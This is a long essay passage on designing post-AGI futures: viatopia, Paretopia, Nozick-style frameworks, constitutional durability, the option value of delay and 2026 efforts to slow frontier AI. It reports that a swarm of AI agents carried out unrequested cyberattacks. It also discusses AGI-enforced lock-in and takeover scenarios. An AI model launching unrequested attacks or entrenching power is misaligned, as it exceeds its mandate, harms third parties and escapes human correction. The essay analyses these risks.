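Simon suggested relying largely on markets instead. Governments would keep several superintelligences in competition and tax activities that harm third parties, and a good future would emerge without anyone describing it. Ord replied that economic theory doesn't guarantee this. Under the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, markets in ideal conditions reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but billions of people could still be poor at that point. Under the second theorem, markets can reach the socially best of these points, but only after a suitable transfer of wealth, which might have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, so someone would still have to decide how to share the wealth from AI in a market viatopia.

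### Getting there by compromise

Another newsletter reader thought MacAskill's "we" hid the real difficulty, which is that people can't agree on anything important. To this reader, expecting a useful consensus was itself utopian. MacAskill's preferred route to a near-best future, which he described to 80,000 Hours, doesn't require consensus. A minority with good values might get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else. He also described two other routes. Reaching a near-best future might be easy, requiring only that people remove obvious evils such as poverty and dictatorship, but then viatopia would hardly matter because society would probably get there anyway. Or most people with power might converge on the right values and act on them, which he thinks could fail in several ways.

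Trade works best when groups want different things. Suppose one group cares about the Earth's biosphere and another wants as many happy lives as possible. The first could look after the Earth while the second settled distant stars, and MacAskill thinks each might get 99.99% of what it would get with complete control. Trade helps much less when both groups want as many happy lives as possible but disagree about what happiness is. If they divide the resources equally, each gets half of what it wanted. Both can do better only if some hybrid kind of life is, by each group's standards, more than half as good as the kind it prefers, and MacAskill guesses that there usually isn't one.

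Forethought has published work on parts of this problem since January. The posts listed by Forethought (2026) include one on grand deals about what happens after AGI and another on moral public goods, which Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor released on Forethought's site in February. A moral public good is something that many people care about a little for ethical reasons, such as relieving poverty. Suppose N people each give up one dollar for it, and each values a dollar spent on it at w times a dollar spent on herself. Everyone gains from the agreement if

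w × N > 1.

If a million people all pay toward the common good, each of them benefits as long as she cares more than a millionth as much about it as about herself. But each would do even better if the others paid and she didn't. MacAskill said that Taylor's analysis left it unclear whether advanced AI would solve this problem. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody could persuade them to join. This is a reason to have a government that can collect the money.

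A minority also needs something to trade with. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast from October, MacAskill and Taylor discuss why donors might spend money on AI labour while AI is improving fastest, and why wealthy people should consider letting others direct their giving. MacAskill's biggest worry about relying on trade is extortion. If opponents of factory farming paid farmers to close their farms, someone could threaten to open the cruellest farm imaginable unless they paid him too. MacAskill has no settled answer, and says that designing a system that allows trade without rewarding threats is a substantial project in itself.

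### Paretopia

The engineer Eric Drexler has a related proposal that MacAskill calls Paretopia. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to effective altruists, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. He was interested in futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is called a Pareto improvement.

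A 2024 article also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* works through the incentives. Two actors each start with half of the world's resources, and each values resources logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same. Each can accept an equal share of future growth or try to seize 90% of the total. Suppose that an actor who tries and fails keeps only what she started with. If total resources are about to grow by 50%, a fair share is worth ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to her, and 90% is worth ln 2.7 ≈ 0.99, so she would gamble even with a 59% risk of failure. If resources are about to grow a thousandfold, the values are about 6.9 and 7.5, and she would gamble only if the risk were below 8%. The gamble would be even less attractive if it could lead to a war that destroyed what she already had.

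The growth has this effect only if people see it coming and treat it as one decision. With or without the growth, 90% is worth ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59 more than an equal share, so a thousandfold gain reduces the temptation only relative to the value of the fair share. Someone who became rich first and considered the division afterwards would be just as tempted as without the growth. The article accepts that a series of small decisions would not have the same result as one large decision. It also argues that most people would care much more about doubling their present income than about doubling a huge windfall, a difference the logarithmic model leaves out.

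Unlike viatopia, Paretopia measures the future against the present rather than against the best that people could achieve. A world in which everyone was ten times richer and nobody was worse off would meet Drexler's standard, even if it had forever lost 99% of the value it could have had. But many more people could probably agree to pursue Paretopia, since they would only have to judge whether they would be better off than today. The argument is weakest for the groups that worry MacAskill, which value every extra galaxy as much as the last. Even if it could gain a thousandfold, such a group would still gamble on seizing 90% as long as the risk of failure was no more than about 44%. Abundance would also do little to satisfy people who want power over others, and the article admits that this remains a problem.

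## Frameworks: designing rules instead of results

A planner can also fix the rules in detail and leave the results to the people who live under them. A framework is a set of rules under which many societies with different ways of life coexist. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic account in the third part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called such a framework "meta-utopia", an environment in which people can try out utopias.

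### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick asks his reader to imagine the world she would most like to live in, and to fill it with any people she likes. Anyone in it who prefers a different world can imagine that one and leave for it, as can the people in the new world. Most worlds will empty quickly. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they think would last. Nozick uses "association" for a world that everyone may leave and "east-berlin" for one that traps some of its members.

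Nobody could rule a stable association by exploiting its other members, because they would leave and form the same association without him. Competition between associations also protects individuals. Suppose an association produces $50 million a year with a certain engineer and $49.9 million without her. If it pays her $60,000, another association where she would be just as useful can offer $70,000, and the bidding continues until she gets the full $100,000 she adds.

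This argument is much weaker after AGI. If a machine can do her work for $500 a year, no community will pay more than that for it. Nozick points out that people also gain from living among others, often without making anyone worse off, so communities might still want her company. But she could no longer count on competition to give her a good income.

Nozick doesn't prove that any stable association exists. If n people living together produced n² units of happiness and shared them equally, each person would get n units, and people would keep leaving for larger communities.

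### Design devices and filter devices

In the real world, these associations correspond to a range of communities that people can join if the members admit them, and leave if they wish. Nozick distinguishes two ways of finding a good society. Planners using a design device work out what the best society would be and then build it, while those using a filter device start with many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. In his framework, the communities are the candidates, and people filter them by leaving or reforming those they dislike. Each community's founders can still follow a blueprint.

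He prefers filtering partly because people differ. He names Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses, among others, and asks which single society would be best for all of them. He lists about twenty questions about such a society, including whether it would have marriage, private property or religion. Even with only two possible answers to each question, there would be about a million kinds of society, or one for every 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. People also disagree about how to trade one good for another, such as leisure for wealth. Separate communities can settle these matters differently without much trouble. But they share one climate, and if any of them builds a dangerous superintelligence, all of them are at risk.

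Nozick's other reason is that planners know too little. Someone who can't describe a good society may still recognise a bad one after living in it. If each new design has a probability p of working well, the chance that at least one of n independent designs does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each design has a 1% chance of success, trying a hundred independent designs gives a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. People also remember what they have tried, so they can return to a rejected arrangement when conditions change.

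The same formula is an argument against filtering when one failure can ruin everyone. If each of a hundred communities has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing something that kills all of humanity, the combined risk is about 9.5% a year. Filtering works for marriage customs and tax systems because their failures mostly hurt the people who tried them, but the planner has to set the rules for weapons and the most powerful AI systems before anyone experiments with them.

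### Archipelago and the morally exploratory world

Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) specifies much more of how such a system would work. Alexander wanted to solve a problem with liberalism. A state that punishes only violence and theft ignores indirect harms such as tobacco advertising, but if it may also punish indirect harms, every group can call what it dislikes a harm and try to ban it. He imagines a newly discovered group of islands where like-minded people start communities with their own charters. Conservative Christians can ban sexual deviancy on one island while libertarians abolish business regulation on another.

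A central government called UniGov has an army to stop invasions and cross-border pollution. Each community decides how much outside information to accept. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and every child has to take a class about the other communities. Nozick also said that children must learn about the alternatives, but he didn't say how. Alexander's class is an improvement, although it conflicts with the community's power over information, and adults who never took it could still be unaware of better places to live. To discourage freeloading, UniGov charges extra tax to people who leave a high-tax community after it has educated their children, which makes leaving more expensive.

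In a footnote to his viatopia essay for Forethought, MacAskill groups Nozick's and Alexander's proposals with his own morally exploratory world, the stable world of many cultures that he described in *What We Owe the Future*. All three could be viatopias. But MacAskill expects the best societies to prevail over time through free choice, whereas Nozick would be content if people kept living in very different ways forever.

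Simon's replies to the essay suggest other filters. In his market version, customers filter by spending money, so the rich count for more than the poor, whereas under Nozick's rules each person who leaves counts once. Simon also proposed an evolutionary version, in which planners maintain many types of civilisation, allow new variants, and arrange selection so that the types with the happiest members spread. Those planners would need some measure of welfare before they began, so they would have to decide in advance part of what the filter was supposed to discover.

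### How a framework could fail

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) sorts the possible futures of such a world by how firmly its cultures keep their identity and how open their borders are.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm identity** | Sealed communities that nobody can leave | Many cultures that stay distinct and learn from one another |
| **Weak identity** | General stagnation | Takeover by one culture |

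The ideas that spread most easily could crowd out the rest without anyone planning it. A state with a decisive lead in AI could also impose its culture by force, or everyone could willingly adopt the same good society and lose what other societies would have discovered. Communities that fear a cultural takeover might have AI screen every incoming message, and eventually seal themselves off. In the stagnant world, communities are sealed off and have also lost their own traditions, so nobody inside or outside can revive them. Ramsahoye compares this to medieval Europe, but without the contact with Islamic and Byzantine learning that helped end its stagnation.

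Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one section of the article, calls the central difficulty the symmetry problem. Closing borders protects a culture from takeover but traps its members, and opening them so that members can leave exposes the culture to takeover again. He thinks the solution is to block only hostile influence, but leaves open whether AI will make that possible.

A small model shows what else a community could do. Suppose contact with outsiders removes a share c of a culture's remaining distinctiveness each year, and upbringing restores a share r of what it has lost. Distinctiveness then settles at

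r / (r + c)

of its original level. If both rates are 2%, the culture keeps half. If upbringing restores 18% a year, it keeps 90% with the same open borders. So a community can stay both open and distinct by raising its children more strictly, but children raised that way may find it harder to imagine leaving. The best of Ramsahoye's four outcomes could therefore conceal some of the harm of the sealed one.

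Ramsahoye describes scenarios but does not measure how likely each one is. He thinks today's world is closer to the sealed communities than to the ideal, because states restrict immigration and own nearly all the land where anyone could found a new society.

### Who enforces the right to leave

Nozick assigns this job to a central authority, which would also prevent invasions and settle disputes between communities. He doesn't say how to control the authority, beyond referring to the usual literature on federations and checks and balances. Alexander's UniGov would burn the city of anyone who used the slightest coercion to keep a member from leaving. Ramsahoye prefers targeted, non-violent action against regimes that trap people. He is harsher towards expansionist cultures and would exclude or even eliminate them if nobody could defend against their influence.

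An enforcer with these powers has to be stronger than any community, and it can't be neutral about how communities live. If a church tells its members never to speak again to anyone who leaves, the enforcer has to decide whether that is coercion or freedom of association. Debts are no easier to judge. Nozick asks what happens when a community has trained a doctor on the agreement that she will practise there, but he gives no answer. The enforcer would have to write a good deal of family and contract law, and people who disliked that law could not escape it by moving to another community.

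Nozick's communities can refuse newcomers, so a person may have the right to leave but nowhere to go. Alexander solves this with a capital that admits everyone. If most people live on an AI dividend from their community, leaving also means losing that income. A worldwide fund that kept paying people wherever they moved would make the right to leave much more useful. Nozick would reject such a fund, because he denies that the central authority may redistribute wealth between communities. Under his rules, a single community could own all the AI companies and owe the others nothing.

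### Whether people choose good societies

Nozick wants the filter only to select communities that people will choose to live in, and their choices are direct evidence of which ones those are. He admits that everyone in a community might accept an atrocious principle. MacAskill needs people's choices to be evidence that a community is morally good, which is much harder to show. Larks had already objected that an attractive society may depend on less attractive ones, and that population limits would keep people out of the best places.

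Letting people choose where to live also leaves out anyone who can't move. A city that ran on the labour of suffering AI systems might attract more people than any other, and the AI systems would have no say. People's choices also depend on their surroundings. Alexander admits that he always takes a donut when colleagues leave an open box in the doctors' lounge, even when he is on a diet, though he would prefer a lounge without them. AI could exploit this weakness far more effectively. Ramsahoye imagines systems that steer people's values so gradually that every step feels voluntary, and governments that create citizens who already want to stay. Nozick had to forbid a version of this in his thought experiment, because otherwise the reader could imagine slaves whose greatest wish was to serve her.

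An unpopular community can outgrow a popular one if it has enough births. Suppose one community grows by 1% a year because people move in, while another loses 0.5% of its members a year to emigration but has enough births to grow by 1.5% overall. If they start at the same size, the second will be about 2.7 times as large as the first after 200 years. Migration is still useful evidence of misery, because people rarely leave their homes and friends without a serious reason, but it is much weaker evidence about which of two tolerable societies is better.

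### How long written rules last

National constitutions provide the best evidence on whether people keep to rules designed for them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimated that half fail by age 18 and that only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the age by which half fail at 19.

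To see whether flexibility helps constitutions last, they used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how often people would amend it in an otherwise average country. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk were the same every year, their yearly chances of ending would be about 0.7% and 4%, respectively.

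Their explanation is that an ambitious president who wants something the constitution forbids will amend it if he can, and may scrap it if he can't. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got their term limits changed by amendment. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela couldn't use the normal procedure, so they replaced the constitution. International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) also credits flexibility for the survival of Norway's constitution, then 200 years old. The American constitution is older and very hard to amend, but Elkins and colleagues point out that judges have adapted it by reinterpreting the text.

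The comparison is biased because it counts any change made through the existing procedure as an amendment, so South Korea's constitution "survived" several complete rewrites. Most amendments are much smaller, however. Across 92 features, a constitution's text after a year of amendments correlated at 0.98 with the text before, compared with 0.53 when a country adopted a new constitution. Calmer countries may also choose easier amendment procedures, although the estimates control for coups, wealth, democracy and ethnic divisions.

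A framework might last for centuries but lose the right to leave in its tenth year if a majority can amend that right. Making the right unamendable, however, gives a frustrated leader more reason to overthrow the whole system. Mexico's one-term limit for presidents had better protection. In force since 1917, it was still intact when Elkins and colleagues wrote, which they attribute to the constitution's great legitimacy. They argue that nobody outside a country enforces its constitution, so it holds only if enough people agree on what counts as a violation and expect others to resist it too. The rule that an embassy gives a ticket to anyone who asks helps with this because everyone can see when officials break it.

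An AGI like the one MacAskill describes, which enforces a constitution, would not need public support, so it could keep enforcing the rules even if people no longer wanted them.

### Frameworks as narrow blueprints

Judged by the four features of a blueprint, a framework is detailed about borders, disputes and departures, but says very little about how to live. Its coverage is narrow, although a community inside it could regulate its members' lives as thoroughly as Plato's rulers would have. Nozick would let people improve most of how the framework operates, but the rule that membership is voluntary would be permanent. On that point his plan is as final as the *Republic*, and he gives nobody the power to change it. He does let individuals sign away their own freedom, so if everyone did, the framework would stop working until their children grew up. Ramsahoye sees the framework as less final,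 and hopes it may eventually lead to "syntopia", in which humanity agrees on a universal morality while people still live in many different ways.

Someone who plans a framework has fewer questions to settle than Plato did, but must still decide who may leave, what they may take with them and who will enforce their right to go. The constitutional evidence favours making most of these rules easy to amend. The right to leave, however, would need a rule simple enough for ordinary people to defend, and an enforcer they could still resist if it broke the rule.

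## What keeping options open is worth

A constitution that is easy to amend, a provisional dividend and a ban on settling other stars before 2100 all give something up today so that people can choose better later. Economists worked out when this is worth doing by studying decisions about nature. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that such a government should develop more cautiously if it doesn't know how much people will value the valley and expects to find out. A planner who relies on a single average value for the valley ignores what she could gain by learning more. Henry (1974) analysed similar choices in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, and in another paper that year he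 called the result the irreversibility effect.

The option value of waiting is the expected value of choosing after some evidence arrives, minus the expected value of the best choice now, minus the cost of the delay:

option value = E[max E(V | design, evidence)] − max E(V | design) − c

Each "max" means that the planner picks the best design given what she knows at that point. The first term can't be smaller than the second, because she can always ignore the evidence and choose as she would have without it. Waiting is therefore better when the evidence improves her choice by more than c, the value lost by delaying.

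### Two designs for a wealth fund

Suppose a government wants to fund its AI dividend permanently. Design A takes shares in AI companies, and design B taxes land and power stations. Which design is right depends on who will earn the profits after AGI, and each is equally likely to be right. The right design is worth 100 to citizens and the wrong one 20. If the government commits to either design now, the expected value to citizens is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.

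If it waits for evidence that is right 80% of the time and follows that evidence, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. The delay reduces this by 4 to 80, so the option value is 20.

During the wait, however, someone else might fix the outcome at 10, perhaps by making private ownership of everything permanent. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth

80(1 − q) + 10q = 80 − 70q,

which falls below 60 once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Better evidence would justify more risk, but even perfect evidence would justify waiting only up to a risk of about 42%. If the evidence is no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth at most 56, and the government should commit now even if nobody threatens to interfere. The evidence has to be right more than 55% of the time just to pay for the delay.

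So waiting pays only under four conditions:

- The planner will learn something relevant.
- She can act on what she learns.
- Delay is cheap.
- Nobody else closes the options in the meantime.

A government that has promised landowners never to tax them fails the second condition, because it could not act on evidence in favour of design B.

The government could also keep its options open without waiting, by adopting design A today and switching to B if the evidence favours B. It would avoid the loss from delay but have to switch half the time, so it could expect 84 − k/2, where k is the value lost by switching. This is better than waiting whenever k is less than 8. A blueprint that people can easily amend may therefore have more option value than a process that leaves the matter undecided. A mixture of A and B would be a hedge, but it would have to be worth more than 80 to be better than waiting.

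According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in return for more at another. For example, a family that can't pay this month's rent may reasonably prefer a flawed dividend now to a better one in ten years, so a process planner has a practical reason to pay something in the meantime.

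### What delay costs

How much is lost by delay depends on whose losses count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what humanity loses by waiting to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives.

Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety before haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what people could do with them, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that a utilitarian who counts every possible future life should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. If each year of waiting loses one part in five billion, as Ord estimates, the same reduction in risk is worth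 a delay of 50 million years.

MacAskill's path-dependence essay for Forethought gives a reason to reduce both figures. He thinks that if humanity died out but other mammals survived, another species would probably evolve to build a civilisation, and that if none did, there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less. Even after that reduction, the figures are still in the millions of years, far longer than anyone needs to choose a constitution.

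People alive today have more to lose from delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only their interests. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching now gives longer expected lives than never launching as long as

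(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x up to about 97%.

But governments can also launch later. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, which lowers the risk over time while 170,000 people a day continue to die of other causes. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is a few years or less. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and a longer wait achieves little if it barely improves. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully, because he expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have the real system to study.

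One of his simplifications makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He gives everyone the same constant risk of death, one in 40 per year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. His own daily figure implies about 62 million. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% today. At his death rate, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. At the real rate, about 0.6 points would be enough.

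The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, though it could be part of a more complicated view. Even people who share his concern for the living can accept a long delay in settling institutions after superintelligence arrives, because the deaths in his model come from waiting for superintelligence itself. Delay therefore does much less harm after AGI than before it, provided nobody has to wait for the final institutions before getting treatment or an income.

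### How the options could close

The risk that someone else will lock in the outcome is harder to estimate. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes several ways this could happen besides an AGI that enforces a constitution. One is that rulers might stop dying. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill also expects that a dictator after AGI could create citizens who sincerely supported him, and so would not need to terrorise a resentful population the way the rulers do in *The Handmaid's Tale*.

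Options could also close without a dictator. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science progresses largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, loving parents could end it by choosing their children's values. Adults could also fix their own values. A believer might alter her brain so that no evidence could shake her faith, or give herself the desire to obey a teacher and to keep that desire. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread the practice well beyond fanatics. If a society set aside fifty years for open debate, most of its members might be unable to change their minds after twenty.

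Other changes would prevent the events that used to break up old arrangements. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, no new weapon or industry would upset the existing order, and rulers with superintelligent advisers would make fewer mistakes. Two countries could also sign a treaty enforced by the AI systems in both armies, if each could inspect the other's systems and confirm that they would uphold the treaty. MacAskill thinks both sides might want this to avoid war. Such a treaty would lock something in, but it could also protect options, for example by stopping either country from claiming other star systems during a debate.

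MacAskill uses historical examples to show that people would use such powers. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938 killed around a million people. These cases are good evidence that the powerful try to entrench their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they will succeed permanently. Stalin's party denounced him three years after his death, so MacAskill's argument depends on the new technologies working as he describes. He also suggests that some options may have started to close long ago. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and has AGI enforce institutions based on the liberal ideas of the country's founders, those founders will have helped determine what happens in the very long run.

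The longer the wait, the greater the risk that somebody closes off the options. At 1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches the 2/7 limit in the wealth-fund example after about 33 years. At 5% a year, it does so after about six and a half. Hanson thinks a long pause needs a world government, but that government could itself close off the options.

### Attempts to buy time in 2026

AI companies and their critics spent much of 2026 arguing about how long to delay superintelligence. In 2023 an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among others, had already asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did not sign it, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

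By September 2026 Amodei wanted to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make AI systems safer. His plan, which he linked to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, has three steps:

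1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not want a pause in 2023 because he thought there was too little to learn from the models of that time. They could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so he compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models a gold mine of information about how AI can go wrong.

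The quality of that information matters as much as the quantity. In his timing paper, Bostrom models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If nothing else changes, a system with an 80% risk passes three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, while a system with a 10% risk does so about 73% of the time and one with a 20% risk about 51% of the time. Such tests would quickly identify a terrible system but would not reliably distinguish between two tolerable ones. Bostrom concludes that companies should decide when to launch based on the test results instead of fixing a date in advance.

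Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call, and OpenAI had already paused training on its latest model for a little over two weeks. Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later in September. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his for the whole industry, but it is voluntary. Six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

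On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would instead limit how fast AI can improve itself. For example, companies could be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

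Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is evidence that extra weeks can be useful, though we can't judge the severity of the problems from their number alone. Competition has continued. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September, including two from Anthropic in November. Anthropic has recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

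Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models will come before AI reaches a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of what Amodei asked for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

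Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that a year or two would not be enough either, and that it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so a slowdown of that length probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

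Amodei and Lifland disagree about two quantities in the wealth-fund example: how much people can learn in a given time, and how likely a rival is to close the options while they wait. A pause shorter than the American lead barely changes the risk from a rival, but a longer one could raise it a great deal. The lead may also change. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, Ord argues that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a laboratory one year ahead could soon be many years ahead in effect. That would give it plenty of time to pause, but also enough power to decide the outcome alone. Ord is more hopeful than most about a treaty, because he expects the danger to become obvious as systems improve and thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

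Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their bill would preserve the options that superintelligence threatens but give up the ones superintelligence would create, although a later Congress could repeal the ban. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto either the ban or a law based on Amodei's principles. As of early December, the delays Anthropic had promised were still only weeks long.

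### Who would hold the options

More time helps little if the people who eventually choose don't want to choose well. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could keep every option open by reflecting at length or giving up power later. He doubts that one would, since he expects a single ruler to have bad values and hear few objections. In the wealth-fund example, a ruler who takes over during the wait and imposes something worth 10 does the same damage as an outsider who closes the options. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance that the eventual decision-makers are well motivated and follow the evidence is above 5/7, or about 71%.

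Sincere people might also close off options. MacAskill observes that leaving values open can seem reckless to anyone who fears what might replace them. A democrat might entrench democracy to keep fascists out forever, and a fascist might entrench fascism for the same reason. People need some doubt about their own values, as well as good intentions, to keep options open.

Ordinary selfishness also matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reports the surprising result that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles, presumably because they count the long lives they might win but not the future generations who might never exist. Giving them better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner instead of more safely. Bostrom's tests have the same weakness, since they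 are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

But an early commitment protects only partly against bad successors, because they may overturn it. Suppose that after the government commits, there is a 20% chance that a tyrant takes over and imposes his own plan, worth 10. The commitment is then worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 instead of 60, and waiting is better as long as the chance of a takeover during the wait is below 3/7, or about 43%. The objection is therefore strongest if an early commitment would restrain a tyrant much better than an open process would. A commitment enforced by an AGI might do that, but it would bind well-meaning successors just as firmly, and half the time it would bind them to the wrong design.

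## Whether deliberation would reach good answers

In the wealth-fund example, waiting is the better choice only if the evidence that arrives is right more than 55% of the time. People will eventually be able to observe who earns the profits after AGI, but they can't observe what makes a future good and must rely almost entirely on further reflection to work that out. Every process approach therefore depends on the premise that people who are free to reflect would reach a good future, or at least a better one than a planner could choose for them now.

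### How narrow the target is

The premise that deliberation would reach good answers is harder to defend if good futures are rare. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that they are very rare. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of a best feasible one, which is a lower bar than near-best. They define such fractions by gambles, with extinction worth 0, so a future is worth less than half if it is worse than a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

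Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond, happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this world could miss most of what was possible because of a single mistake that nobody in it notices. Its citizens might own digital minds that deserved much better lives. They might instead give digital minds the vote and soon find themselves in the minority, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a special way. They might also be wrong about whether bliss is all that matters, and so either refuse to create beings that feel constant bliss but understand nothing, or fill the galaxy with them. Often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

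A toy model shows how one flaw can do so much damage. Suppose that the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as freedom and the treatment of digital minds, each between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If a future's value is the product of its scores on five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only about 0.07, although its average score is 0.74. If each score is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more.

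This result depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calculates that with hundreds of factors the average future might be worth something like 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. It also objects that a scale from 0 to 1 leaves out futures worse than extinction. For a process planner, the assumption that the factors are independent matters more, because good deliberation might improve all of them together. In the extreme case where all five always have the same score, the average future is worth 1/6, more than five times as much as when they are independent.

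How hard it is to reach a mostly-great future also depends on the moral theory. People could reach roughly 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Theories with an upper limit on value can be satisfied at a smaller scale. But if they count good and bad things separately, a single star system full of misery could be enough to keep a civilisation of billions of galaxies from being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a few theories that are easy to satisfy, and those have odd consequences. On one of them, a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness cancel out, so adding one happy star system makes the whole future mostly great.

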